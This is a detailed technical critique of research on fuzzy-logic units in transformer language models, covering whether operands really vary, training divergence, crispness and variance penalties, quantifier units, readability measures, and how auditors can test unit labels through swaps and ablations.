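The architecture guarantees that a set-operator unit multiplies two operands, but not that both vary. If B is stuck at b, the pair outputs b·A and (1 − b)·A, which are the same feature at two strengths. If b is one half, both outputs are A/2. An unused operand would naturally settle at one half, because B's weighted sum is 0 if its weights shrink to 0, and the sigmoid of 0 is one half.

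Oskin presents this as useful because a pair that doesn't need B can act as an ordinary unit with one input. A plain product of two weighted sums can't do this, because it is always 0 if either sum is 0. This fallback helps training, but the word "and" no longer describes anything the unit does when it uses it, even though the formula is still arithmetically correct.

One possible reason why B would drop out rather than A is that its gradient is weaker early in training. Starting weights are usually small, so B begins near one half. The gradient for u is proportional to A·B and the gradient for v to A·(1 − B), so u and v begin to grow in almost the same direction. The gradient for B is proportional to A·(u − v), and u − v is still close to zero. A starts learning as soon as u and v are no longer zero, even if they are nearly equal. The training method also continually shrinks all weights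 a little, which pulls an operand with a weak gradient back towards one half.

To find out how many pairs really use both operands, Oskin measured how much B varies across the tokens for which A is active. A score near 0 means that B hardly distinguishes between those tokens. Of the 257 active pairs in layer 0, the first layer, 221 scored below 0.02, 28 scored between 0.02 and 0.10, and only eight scored higher. In layer 6, all five active pairs scored below 0.02.

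With stricter criteria for both operands, Oskin found fewer than ten two-operand units in the whole model, almost all of them in layer 0. In the clearest example, A responds mainly to very common tokens such as "the" and the comma. The A·B unit also responds to these tokens, while the A·(1 − B) unit responds to words such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo". Oskin reads the pair as "frequent token and not content word". The connective seems to be right, but A can't simply mean "frequent token", because A·(1 − B) can be high for "Antonio" only if A is high for it too.

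### What layer averages can show

Oskin also draws conclusions about the whole network from average operand values. The first three columns of numbers below come from the paper, and the last is the average of A times the average of B.

| Layer | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of A·B | Mean of A × mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.484 | 0.134 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.504 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
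| 2 | 0.028 | 0.501 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.504 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.051 | 0.503 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.508 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 11 | 0.067 | 0.506 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The paper concludes that B carries information only in layer 0, because its average there differs from one half and the average of A·B is much higher. It concludes that the units in every deeper layer have become single-operand units.

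The averages don't support this. B would average 0.5 if it were stuck at one half, but also if it were exactly 1 for half the tokens and exactly 0 for the rest, which would be perfect Boolean behaviour. The average of A·B can't distinguish these cases either. It is close to the product of A's and B's averages in every layer, so it falls after layer 0 almost entirely because A's average falls. A low average for A is not a sign of lost logic, since a detector for something rare should be near 0 for most tokens.

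A test based on variance gives a different result for the deeper layers. Oskin applied it to three later versions of the model, which have extra units for tracking earlier tokens. In 43% to 49% of their pairs, one operand was nearly constant. In 51% to 55%, both operands varied independently, and in the rest, B largely duplicated A. These figures are averages over all 12 layers, so some pairs outside layer 0 must have two varying operands in those versions. Oskin cautions that the test counts an operand as varying even if it moves only slightly around one half, which would add very little logic.

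The claim that logic erodes during language training is based on the same kind of average. Over the two passes through the text, the mean of A·B in layer 0 fell steadily from 0.195 to 0.087. If B's average stayed near 0.48, this would only mean that A's average fell from about 0.41 to 0.18, which could happen because the units lost their logic or because A became more selective. Measuring discrimination at several points in training would help distinguish these explanations, but the published scores come from a single point.

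The evidence that logic hardens on parity is better. In 15 runs on lists of seven to nine bits, the share of units that used both operands was 0.6% before the network suddenly learned the task and 47.5% at the moment it did, even though the units could have fallen back to one operand, as they can in the language model. Oskin concludes that a network keeps the logic that is useful for its task. The parity results support this well for small networks, but the contrast with language is weaker because it compares a count of two-operand units on parity with an average output in the language model. The language model also has three GELU units for every set-operator unit, so it can do most of its computation without any logic.

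The discrimination scores therefore show only that most active layer-0 pairs barely use B and a few use it clearly, which is a narrower claim than the averages seem to support. It remains uncertain how much logic the deeper layers contain and whether it declines during training. The set-operator units account for 30% to 47% of the feed-forward output in every layer, and deleting those in layer 0 seriously damages the model. These results don't show that the pairs use B, however, because a pair can matter a great deal while using only A.

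### Too many logical units

If a quarter of the units can have explicit formulas with almost no increase in perplexity, an overseer would want formulas for all of them. Oskin tried larger shares of the units, with one run for each share.

| Share of set-operator units | Outcome of one pass (about 273,000 steps) |
|---|---|
| 25% | Finished |
| 50% | Finished |
| 75% | Diverged at about step 136,000 |
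| 90% | Diverged at about step 24,000 |
| 95% | Diverged at about step 32,000 |
| 100% | Diverged at about step 16,000 |

A run counted as diverged if its current perplexity rose above 100 after the first 15,000 steps. The failures were sudden. The 75% model seemed to be training normally at step 123,000. When it diverged, its perplexity jumped from 51 to 305 within 250 steps. The average since the start of training, which developers usually watch, rose only from 92 to 94. A model with set-operator units in layer 0 alone also diverged, at step 202,000.

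Three of the eight ordinary models in *Through the Looking Glass* also failed to train properly, ending with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, so the training settings are somewhat unreliable even without logical units. If runs with more than 50% set-operator units failed only as often as Oskin's ordinary models, the chance of all four failing would be about 2%, so the larger share probably does cause failures. The exact steps are much weaker evidence, as is the single failure with logical units in layer 0. The 50% model finished with a perplexity of 21.6, the same as the best of the three failed ordinary models, so its extra perplexity may come from the logical units or from another bad run.

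The proposed explanation is saturation. During training, the weights that produce A grow to two to four times their original size, and about half of operand values end up on the flat ends of the sigmoid. Oskin suggests that the gradients there are tiny but change sharply, that stacking many such layers makes a sudden, self-reinforcing change likely, and that GELU units prevent this by giving the gradient another path. The paper calls this mechanism plausible but unverified. Tiny gradients explain slow learning more directly than they explain a sudden explosion.

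Two attempted repairs are some evidence against a simpler explanation, that the all-logical model fails because the layer's output grows too large. Holding the size of the output constant only delayed the failure to step 19,000. Adding a linear path alongside the logical units delayed it to step 69,000. Later versions with different training pressures have trained without any GELU units.

If saturation is the cause, anyone who wants readable units faces a conflict, because an operand on the flat end of the sigmoid is also a crisp one. However, much of the saturation here may be uninformative. A averages below 0.1 in every layer listed except layer 0, so it is close to 0 for most tokens, and both units in the pair are then close to 0 whatever B is.

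Van Krieken and colleagues show that the product gives one operand a weak gradient when the other is low, and that the gradient can vanish along a chain of many products. Oskin cites them for the claim that gradient descent tends to soften crisp fuzzy operators, and presents the erosion in layer 0 as a case of what they predicted, but they don't make that claim. A vanishing gradient would tend to leave an operand where it is, not move it towards one half, so any softening would need another cause. Van Krieken and colleagues also studied formulas in the loss, and they describe networks that use connectives as neurons as a separate line of work.

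### Units that remember earlier tokens

Whether "than" is likely to come next depends on whether a word such as "more" has just occurred. Set-operator units combine features only at the current token, and Oskin suspected that this was why the model did poorly on some kinds of grammar. Later versions therefore add quantifier units, which apply "there exists" and a kind of proportion to the text so far. Each has a membership value Mₜ, a sigmoid of a weighted sum at token t, and two running values:

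- "there exists": Eₜ = max(Mₜ, γ·Eₜ₋₁)
- "proportion": Pₜ = (1 − λ)·Mₜ + λ·Pₜ₋₁

Each unit has its own learned γ and λ, which determine how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. With γ = 1, E is the highest membership value so far. This is the maximum version of "there exists", so one clear example is enough to make it true, unlike with the averages used in logic tensor networks. With λ close to 1, P is an average that changes slowly. Oskin describes λ = 1 as an average over all earlier tokens, but under this formula P would never change.

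Oskin tested a version without forgetting, one with learned forgetting, and one that also learns how strongly each layer's quantifier units write. The table shows accuracy after the first and second pass through the text. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage from its wider context.

| Model | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| GELU only | 80.7%, then 82.3% | 25.4%, then 27.5% |
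| Set-operator units | 78.8%, then 79.0% | 26.2%, then 27.3% |
| With quantifiers, no forgetting | 79.5%, then 79.3% | 25.4%, then 27.1% |
| With learned forgetting | 80.0%, then 80.0% | 25.0%, then 27.9% |
| With learned forgetting and strength | 81.0%, then 81.0% | 27.1%, then 26.4% |

The last version closed the grammar gap after the first pass and reduced it from 3.3 to 1.3 percentage points after the second. Each result comes from one run, and Oskin hasn't checked whether the gains came from the constructions that depend on earlier words. The first-pass LAMBADA scores all fall between 25.0% and 27.1%. The five successful ordinary models in *Through the Looking Glass* ranged from 24.8% to 27.4% on the same test, so the differences among the first-pass scores could easily be due to chance.

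The paper also reports that in the last version, the two-operand logic moves into deeper layers instead of eroding as before. This claim again relies on the mean of A·B, which fell from 0.059 to 0.037 in layer 0 and rose from 0.008 to 0.014 in layer 8. But more direct signs of logic became weaker. The operands became less crisp, and the standard deviation of B dropped from 0.26 to 0.20, compared with 0.5 for an operand that switches evenly between 0 and 1.

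Before training, the forgetting rates were about 0.99, at which E takes 69 tokens to fall by half. After training, E took 1.5 tokens to fall by half in the median "there exists" unit and about 18 in the most persistent one. A label such as "a comparative has occurred earlier in the text" would therefore be wrong for every one of these units, but "a comparative occurred a token or two ago" could be right.

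### The unit that writes "than"

Oskin identified four quantifier units in layer 9 that have readable grammatical roles. All four appear in both versions with learned forgetting. The numbers are membership values from single examples.

| Responds to | Example | Raises the probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Comparatives, such as "more" and "rather" | "rather": 0.95 | "than" |
| Passive participles, such as "made" and "caused" | "made": 0.72 | "by" |
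| Verbs of motion or change, such as "turning" and "put" | "turning": 0.84 | "into" |
| "Neither" and "either" | "neither": 0.57 | "nor" and "or" |

A common way to name a unit is to find which words in the model's vocabulary its output vector makes more likely. This method would label the first unit "than". But the unit's average membership value is only 0.05 on "than", and between 0.55 and 0.64 on "more" and "less". An overseer who took the label to mean that the unit detects "than" would be wrong about nearly every token that activates it. A faithful label has to mention both what activates the unit and which word it makes more likely, for example "a comparative has just occurred, so 'than' is more likely".

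Even the input side of that label is ambiguous. An average of 0.6 on "more" could come from a unit that responds moderately to every "more", or from one that responds strongly in some sentences and barely in others. The second kind of unit might be detecting comparisons that "than" is about to complete, which is a narrower property than being a comparative.

Oskin argues that the units learned to hold their values for just as long as the grammar requires, because the word each one predicts comes one or two tokens later, but the match is looser than that. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so it predicts the "than" in "rather than" at "rather", where the unit is already active and needs no memory. In "neither quick nor", the unit has to hold its value from "neither" for one token. At the median forgetting rate, a value of 0.57 would have dropped to about 0.36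 by then, which would round to false. Short memories are also typical of quantifier units throughout the network, most of which have no known grammatical role, so these four constructions can't explain them all.

These four detectors are the most readable units in the study, but none of them combines two operands. Each has a single membership value and a fading memory, so it is readable because its input is bounded and its output is recognizable, not because it computes "and" or "not". A unit can also have a recognizable output without fuzzy logic. For example, *Legible-by-Construction* describes a unit in an ordinary GELU model that favours "best", "worst" and "first".

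Oskin estimates that people could name about 2% of the whole network's parameters, or about 4% excluding the GELU units, which nobody expected to be readable. The nameable feed-forward units are mostly in the last layers and make up about a quarter of the feed-forward units in the final layer. Oskin calls the estimate a floor, because a unit can have a clear role without favouring particular words. But for feed-forward units, the estimate depends on whether the output matches recognizable words. The unit that writes "than" passes that test even though its name misdescribes its input, so the share of units with faithful labels could also be lower than the estimate.

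## Training fuzzy units to stay readable

Ordinary language-model training does not push operands toward 0 or 1. *Legible-by-Construction* describes two models whose logical units were trained only to predict text, and at most 1% of their operands were "selective". An operand is selective if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and it varies noticeably from token to token. Oskin therefore added a term to the loss that penalizes intermediate values.

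The penalty for an operand value v is v(1 − v). It is 0.25 when v is one half, 0.09 when v is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when v is 0 or 1. It applies to A and B rather than to the products the units compute from them, because penalizing the products hardly affects the operands. When Oskin used a different penalty to push the products towards 0, the share of crisp operand values rose only from 50% to 51%.

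### Dead units also score zero

Let μ be an operand's average value over many tokens, and let E stand for "the average of". The average penalty is E[v] − E[v²]. The variance is E[v²] − μ², so E[v²] equals the variance plus μ², and therefore

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − variance.

The table applies this to four operands.

| Operand | Mean | Variance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
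| 1 for half of the tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 for one token in a hundred, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Always one half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The penalty gives the same score to an operand that is always 0, which carries no information, and to one that is 0 and 1 equally often, which carries as much information as a true-or-false value can.

The variance has a minus sign in this identity, so if the mean stays the same, a lower penalty requires a higher variance. The identity therefore doesn't support Oskin's conclusion in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* that the penalty is "a variance-minimizer in disguise". The penalty's gradient explains the danger better. The derivative of v(1 − v) is 1 − 2v, so the penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If an operand ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty pushes it towards 0 on every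 token, even if the differences between tokens are useful. Only the prediction loss can counteract this. Once the operand is close to 0 everywhere, the sigmoid is saturated, and almost no gradient is left to move it away from 0.

Oskin observed this collapse in a model that also has bounded operands in its attention layers. With the crispness penalty on the feed-forward operands, only 2% of them were selective, and most of the others were constant. Perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, was 240, compared with 153 when the feed-forward operands had no penalty. The feed-forward penalty also reduced the selective share of the attention operands from 27% to 20%.

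### Why the same penalty had helped before

In *Legible-by-Construction*, which Oskin published earlier the same month, the crispness penalty made feed-forward operands more readable. The models in that paper kept half or three quarters of their feed-forward units as ordinary GELU units. The table also includes runs that added the sparsity penalty, which pushes values towards 0. Constant operands barely vary between tokens.

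| Logical units | Penalties on operands | Values near 0 or 1 | Values above 0.9 | Selective | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 50% | 0.9% | 1% | 58% |
| 25% | Crispness | 91% | 32.7% | 25% | 70% |
| 25% | Crispness and sparsity | 95% | 3.5% | 13% | 85% |
| 50% | None | 50% | 0.6% | 0% | 52% |
| 50% | Crispness | 81% | 17.5% | 11% | 69% |
| 50% | Crispness and sparsity | 86% | 1.9% | 15% | 73% |

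The two papers differ less than they seem to. The crispness penalty also increased the share of constant operands in these models, from 58% to 70% and from 52% to 69%. The 2% in the collapsed model is no lower than the 0% to 1% in models without a penalty.

The models differ most clearly in quality. With the crispness penalty alone, the earlier models had LAMBADA perplexities of 115.7 and 109.9, close to the ordinary model's 109.4, probably because their many GELU units could compensate for the dead logical units. The later paper calls its collapsed model fully Boolean, which would leave no GELU units to compensate, although its appendix puts the share of logical units in the experiments below the level at which training diverges. The selective share under the crispness penalty also falls from 25% to 11% to 2% across the three models, as one would expect if GELU units protect the logical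 ones. But each figure comes from a single run, and the models differ in other ways.

*Legible-by-Construction* recommends the crispness penalty without the sparsity penalty for units that compute "and". The selective shares support this only for the model with 25% logical units, but the share of values above 0.9 supports it for both models. "A and B" is high only when both operands are high on the same token. If the operands are independent and each is high on 17.5% of tokens, both are high on about 3%. If each is high on 1.9%, both are high on about one token in 2,800, and the unit almost never responds.

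### Requiring a minimum variance

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* fixes this with a second penalty, max(0, 1 − variance/0.003), averaged over the operands. A constant operand gets a penalty of 1, and an operand with a variance of at least 0.003 gets none. A detector that is fully on for one token in a hundred has a variance of 0.0099, so it isn't penalized. Requiring a minimum average value instead could force this detector to respond to tokens it should ignore. The penalty has to be active from the first training step because saturated operands recover very slowly.

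With this term on both kinds of layer, LAMBADA perplexity fell from 240 to 144, and accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test, rose from 78.2% to 81.9%. Oskin also applied it to one kind of layer at a time.

| Minimum variance in | Selective, feed-forward | Selective, attention | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 20% | 23.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 23% | 34% | about 20.4 |
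| Attention layers | 8% | 49% | about 20.4 |
| Both | 25% | 45% | 20.1 |

Repairing either kind of layer restores most of the quality, but each repair mainly restores selectivity in the operands it acts on. When only the attention layers have the term, perplexity is almost as good as in the full repair, but just 8% of the feed-forward operands are selective. A developer who tracked only perplexity would not notice that most of the feed-forward logical units were unreadable.

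### A low threshold

The variance threshold of 0.003 is easy to reach. An operand that switches evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, more than eighty times as much. Oskin reports that the crisp operands in the trained models typically have variances only three to five times the threshold, and that about 90% of an average operand's values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

Those averages are consistent with a detector that is fully on for about 1% of tokens, but also with an operand that is 0 for 90% of tokens and 0.33 for the rest, which has a variance of 0.0098. That operand counts as selective although it never rounds to true, so a label such as "A and B" would be false for every token. The share of values above 0.9, which *Legible-by-Construction* reports, would distinguish the two cases.

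Because so many operands sit just above the threshold, a small drift in variance can change the count a lot. Oskin warns that the selective share can swing by tens of percentage points between checkpoints while the share of crisp values hardly moves, and so reports the selective share only at the end of training. A difference of a few percentage points in selective share between two models means little.

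The minimum-variance term also uses the same threshold as the readability measure. Oskin presents this as an advantage, since the term is the measure written as a loss. But training then directly rewards each operand for passing the test, so a higher pass rate is weak evidence that the operands became easier to understand. An operand could pass by varying just enough, in a way no person could describe.

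The term did not directly reward some of the other improvements. Perplexity and grammar scores improved, which suggests that the revived operands are useful. The share of attention operands that were selective also rose from 20% to 34% when only the feed-forward layers had the term. Neither result shows that an operand has a meaning a person could name.

### Units that are partly logical

Oskin's next version lets each unit learn its own mixture of logic and GELU, instead of reserving a fixed share of units for GELU. Each unit learns a number α between 0 and 1 and outputs α times its logical value plus 1 − α times the GELU of A's weighted sum. Every α starts at about 0.9. A penalty in the loss grows with 1 − α and with the size of the vector the unit writes, which discourages the network from relying on GELU.

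| Charge for using GELU | Average α | Units with α above 0.9 | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0% | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.2% | 24.9% | 81.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 9.2% | 23.7% | 80.8% |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.81 | 19.7% | 23.2% | 80.9% |

The version with the rising penalty is the most readable by Oskin's measure, with 78% of its feed-forward operands and 50% of its attention operands selective. Another 11% of the feed-forward operands are constant. The evidence that it performs as well as an ordinary model is weaker than the paper suggests. Its grammar score matches the ordinary model's 80.7%, but its LAMBADA accuracy is lower than that of all five successful ordinary models in *Through the Looking Glass*.

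In the run without a penalty on GELU, the average α fell from 0.9 to 0.51, so training moved the units a long way towards GELU. The high starting value and the penalty account for much of the logic in the final model. Oskin takes the fact that no unit in any of these runs had an α below 0.1 as a sign that the model "wants the legible operators", but the run without a penalty suggests the opposite.

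The mixture also makes the labels less reliable. Suppose a unit labelled "A and B" has α = 0.81, A's weighted sum is 5, and B is 0. A is then about 0.99, and the logical part is correctly 0. But the GELU of 5 is about 5, so the unit outputs about 0.19 × 5 = 0.95 even though "A and B" is false. The 78% describes only the operands, so it does not capture this error. An operand can be perfectly crisp while the unit's output depends mainly on GELU.

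Oskin also states that logical operators carry 87% of the computation that drives predictions. This figure appears to be an average of α weighted toward units with larger output vectors, since it is 51% in the run without a penalty, where no unit has an α above 0.9. The average doesn't account for the size of GELU's output, which has no upper limit, whereas the logical part never exceeds 1.

### Detecting is easier than naming

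A selective operand responds decisively to some tokens and not to others, but those tokens need not have anything in common. *Legible-by-Construction* lists one attention operator that responds most to "body", "mind", "love", "point" and "idea", and another that responds most to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not", and the measure counts both as selective.

Some kinds of token are easy to detect with a single unit. For each of several kinds, Oskin searched layer 10 of the model with learned mixtures for the "A and B" unit that best separated that kind from all other tokens. Given one token of the kind and one other token, the best unit told them apart every time for newlines, 97% of the time for digits and 75% of the time for capitalized words.

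Oskin counted a unit as nameable if the words that its output makes more likely belong to a recognizable category. By this test, 38.7% of the feed-forward units were nameable, about half the share of operands that respond cleanly (78%). Part of the gap comes from the method. Oskin interpreted every layer's output as if it were already in the form that the last layer uses to choose a word, but the middle layers represent information differently. A tuned lens corrects for this with a learned conversion from each layer's representation to the final one. When Oskin included units that passed either with or without the lens, the nameable share rose to 65.3% overall, and from 15% to 73% in one layer.

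That leaves about 35% of the units without a name. Oskin treats the nameable units as a subset of the selective ones. If that is right, only about 13% of the units respond cleanly but lack a name, and the other 22% do not respond cleanly. In the last layer, only about 10% of units are nameable, which Oskin attributes to units there making fine adjustments to many words at once. The lens makes little difference in that layer because the representation is already nearly final.

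The 65.3% probably overestimates the share of faithful labels. Each unit gets two chances to pass, and a list of words can fit a category by luck, so the figure should be compared with the rate for random output vectors. The labels in this test also describe what a unit writes, which can differ from what it detects, as in the unit that writes "than" after detecting a comparative.

The lens is also a second fitted model, and logical units were supposed to make such a model unnecessary. Oskin uses it on the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". Without the lens, words related to this answer become visible only in layers 9 to 11. With it, "worst" is already visible in the feed-forward output of layer 3, and "opposite" in that of layer 5. But the lens is fitted to match the final state, so it could turn an early clue, such as the presence of "best",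 into the answer itself. Some of the six-layer difference may also come from the choice of position, because the reading without the lens uses the last position in the prompt, while the reading with it uses whichever position gave the most relevant words.

An operand's name can be accurate but too coarse to use in a logical label. *Legible-by-Construction* describes a unit of the form "A and not B" whose operands both respond to determiners, words such as "the" and "my". Its label would be "determiner and not determiner", a contradiction in classical logic. The unit still responds to some tokens, and its output makes "most", "greatest" and "best" more likely. The two operands must respond to different determiners or in different contexts, and the names don't reflect this difference.

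### Fewer copies of the same detector

A count of selective operands can include many near-copies. In the model with learned mixtures, the average absolute correlation between two operands in the same layer was 0.51, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Copies are a particular problem when they are paired with each other, because if A and B are crisp and always equal, "A and B" is just A, and "A and not B" is never true.

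Oskin added a decorrelation penalty, the average squared correlation over all pairs of operands in a layer. The table shows the effect of increasing its weight. "Inputs" is the number of simpler signals, such as tokens and earlier concepts, needed to reconstruct what a unit responds to. "Readers" is the average number of later units that respond to the same concept. The selective shares are averages over three late checkpoints.

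| Weight of the penalty | Average correlation | Inputs | Readers | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 20.8 | 78.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 71.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 9.4 | 2.7 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 14.9 | 1.4 | 62.2% |

At the highest penalty weight, LAMBADA accuracy was 23.9%, compared with 23.2% without the penalty, so the penalty did not visibly reduce quality. It changed which part of a label is hard to check. When few parts of the network read a unit, an overseer has fewer places to check to see how the network uses it. But a unit that combines 15 signals is harder to name than one that combines two.

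Oskin favours the highest weight because changes to a single unit then disturb the rest of the model less. For readability alone, the lowest weight looks better. It removed most of the correlation and reduced both the inputs and the readers, while the selective share fell by only 7.5 points. Oskin also raises a possible drawback that none of these tests would detect. Shared concepts may help a model combine familiar ideas in new ways, so a model without them could do worse on text unlike its training data.

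### A model with no GELU units

The mixtures still left some GELU in every unit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin trained a model whose feed-forward units are all logical, using the product for "and". The original version had diverged early in training. The new one adds a training objective that controls when each layer starts to represent the answer. A layer's internal state, read as a prediction, should be unrelated (orthogonal) to the final prediction in the first half of the network and point in the same direction in the second half.

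All eight training runs of the new model succeeded, compared with five of eight for the ordinary model. Its perplexities were between 19.23 and 19.43, within the range of the successful ordinary models. Oskin credits the new objective for the improved success rate but doesn't explore why it works. It may not be the only solution, because *Legible-by-Construction* mentions a fully logical feed-forward layer that trained with the crispness penalty alone and diverged when the sparsity penalty was added.

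Oskin compared this model with simpler ones, where each unit applies a single function to one weighted sum. One used the sigmoid and another used softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which also always rises with its input but has no upper limit. The readability test asks whether a unit's weights predict which tokens activate it most:

1. Rank 512 candidate tokens by how strongly the unit's weights should respond to each.
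2. Place each token in real contexts and rank the tokens by the unit's average output.
3. Compare the top K tokens in the two rankings and correct the overlap for chance, so that 0 means no better than guessing.

| Type of unit | LAMBADA accuracy | Agreement, top 8 | Agreement, top 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 24.8% to 27.4% | 58.9% | −9.5% |
| Sigmoid | 24.3% to 27.4% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Softplus | 22.4% to 26.9% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
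| Logical (operand A) | 23.4% to 27.4% | 78.8% | 82.8% |

The logical units are much easier to read than GELU units on this test, but no easier than plain sigmoid or softplus units. All three score about as high as the test can measure. When Oskin repeated the second step for the sigmoid model with different contexts, the two results agreed only 79.2% of the time for the top 8 and 81.6% for the top 256.

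These functions share the advantage of preserving order. GELU's output falls as its input rises to about −0.75, and increases only after that. For example, an input of −2 gives about −0.05, while the larger input of −0.75 gives −0.17. About 60% of the ordinary model's inputs to GELU are below −0.75, where the order is reversed. To check this explanation, Oskin applied a sigmoid to the weighted sums from a trained GELU model before averaging. Agreement for the top 8 rose from about 67% to 99%, with no change to the model's weights.

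This test doesn't measure crispness, because an operand that ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6 can still rank every token correctly. Oskin found sigmoid models trained with and without the crispness penalty to be equivalent, but the penalty could still be useful for logical labels. Labeling a plain sigmoid unit only requires naming what activates it, while a label like "A and not B" also requires operands close enough to 0 or 1 for the arithmetic to match the logic.

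A poor model can also have high agreement. The three ordinary runs that failed to train properly scored higher on a version of this test than all five successful ones, and the same happened with the sigmoid models. In most of the failed runs, the early layers represented much less variety, so there was less to read. A readability score is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring the model's quality.

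The logical units have a second readable operand. On the version of the test that Oskin used to compare training runs, operand A scored 68.5% to 72.0% and operand B 64.7% to 68.9%, while the single input of a GELU unit scored 33.6% to 38.4%. To test whether B adds information, Oskin took the 40 tokens that most activate A in each unit and split them by whether B was high or low. Tokens within each group were 31% more similar to one another than tokens in the undivided set, while a random split made almost no difference. B therefore separates A's tokens consistently, but similarity was measured using the model's own representation of words, so the split may not match a distinction a person could name.

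## Testing a logical label and using it for oversight

An operand can respond to a recognizable set of tokens even if the rest of the network doesn't use the unit it belongs to, so an auditor has to experiment on both the unit and the network around it to find out whether a label is faithful. Suppose a unit in a chatbot is labeled "the user asks for a password and is not an administrator" and supposedly makes the chatbot refuse. If A is "asks for a password" and B is "is an administrator", the label is "A and not B". The table lists four tests of this label, from least to most intrusive.

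| Test | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the unit's output with the label on held-out inputs | The operands' names and their crispness on ordinary inputs | Rare combinations of A and B, and whether the network uses the unit |
| Set A and B by hand | The connective, and whether the chatbot's answer depends on it | Wrong names for the operands |
| Copy A or B from one input to another | The connective and its use, at values the operands really take | Names that fit the test inputs by coincidence |
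| Remove the unit, or the direction it writes | Whether the network needs it | The connective and the names |

Agreement on held-out inputs can be high even if no input tests the "not" in the label. If one input in a hundred asks for a password (A), and one in a hundred of those comes from an administrator (B), A and B are both true for one input in 10,000. A unit that ignores B would match the label 99.99% of the time, and a test set of 5,000 inputs would probably contain none where the two disagree. The auditor should therefore report agreement separately for each row of the truth table.

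Setting the operands by hand covers every row of the truth table. In a set-operator unit, however, the formula A·(1 − B) already determines the output for values of 0 and 1, so the test is more useful with values the operands actually take. Suppose A ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, but B only from 0.45 to 0.55. All four combinations of extreme values then round to the right answer. Yet when A is 0.95, moving B across its whole range changes the output only from 0.52 to 0.43, so the unit mostly computes A. The auditor should also record the chatbot's answer, because even a unit with a perfect truth table may have no effect on later layers. But setting B to 1 while other units still represent the user as a visitor puts the network in a state that may never have occurred in training.

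### Swapping values between inputs

Copying avoids some of that artificiality. The auditor runs the chatbot on a password request from a visitor and on a greeting from an administrator, then repeats the first run with B taken from the second. If the label is faithful, the chatbot should now treat the request as an administrator's and stop refusing. Causal abstraction generalizes this test. Researchers write the supposed computation as a small program, match each of its variables to an internal value of the network, and count how often a swap in the network has the effect the program predicts.

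How well the swap tests the operand's name depends on the inputs. If every administrator in the test set writes formally, B could mean "writes formally" and still pass. To distinguish the two meanings, the test set must include administrators who write casually and visitors who write formally.

Causal abstraction also gives weaker evidence when researchers may recode the network's internal state before swapping. In most networks no single unit stands for "administrator", so they search for a transformation of the state that isolates it. If the transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, it can map almost any internal state to the values the program needs, in a way that makes each swap lead to the right answer. A perfect score may then reflect the transformation more than the network. Set-operator units have an advantage because A and B already have fixed places in the network, so an auditor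 can swap them without recoding the state first.

### Removing units and directions

Removal is the most drastic test, but it reveals little about why the network depends on a unit. It also requires choosing what to put in the unit's place. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin compared replacing a unit's output with zero, with its average and with its output on a different input. The results were within seven percentage points of each other when the aim was to find which components were necessary for a prediction, but differed severalfold when the aim was to find a small set that could produce the prediction alone. Removal also lowered the predicted token's score by only 42% to 50% of what the removed components had contributed, because the remaining ones partly compensated.

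In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin tested the most readable set-operator unit in layer 0, whose label was close to "frequent token and not content word". Deleting its output, or flipping B, changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in perplexity. Deleting all the set-operator units in layer 0 raised the loss by 2.23 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about nine. Deleting the set-operator units in every layer raised it by 5.16 nats, but deleting the same number of random GELU units raised it by 4.63, so most of that increase had nothing to do with logic.

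Oskin's explanation is that many units carry the same information. To test this, Oskin removed a direction, which means deleting everything the layer's units write along one line in a 768-dimensional space. Removing the direction that separates function words from content words increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. Removing a direction linked to sentence boundaries increased it 228 times as much.

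These ratios are less impressive than they seem because the random directions used for comparison carry much less variance, on average 1/768 of the variance in a layer's output. If damage is proportional to the variance removed, any direction with 19% of the variance would do 148 times as much damage as a random one, regardless of what it represents. Another direction with the same variance would be a better control. The test also removes what GELU units write, so it can show that the network uses the distinction between function and content words, but not that "and not" produces it.

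*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* measures how many different things a layer's "A and B" units contribute. Oskin deleted all of these units in a layer, then restored an approximation of their combined output using a limited number of directions. Restoring 95% of the effect on the loss took four directions in layer 0 and about 256 in layers 9 and 10. Each of the layer-0 patterns could be reproduced almost perfectly by a single unit, with a correlation above 0.9. The deep-layer patterns combined 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7.

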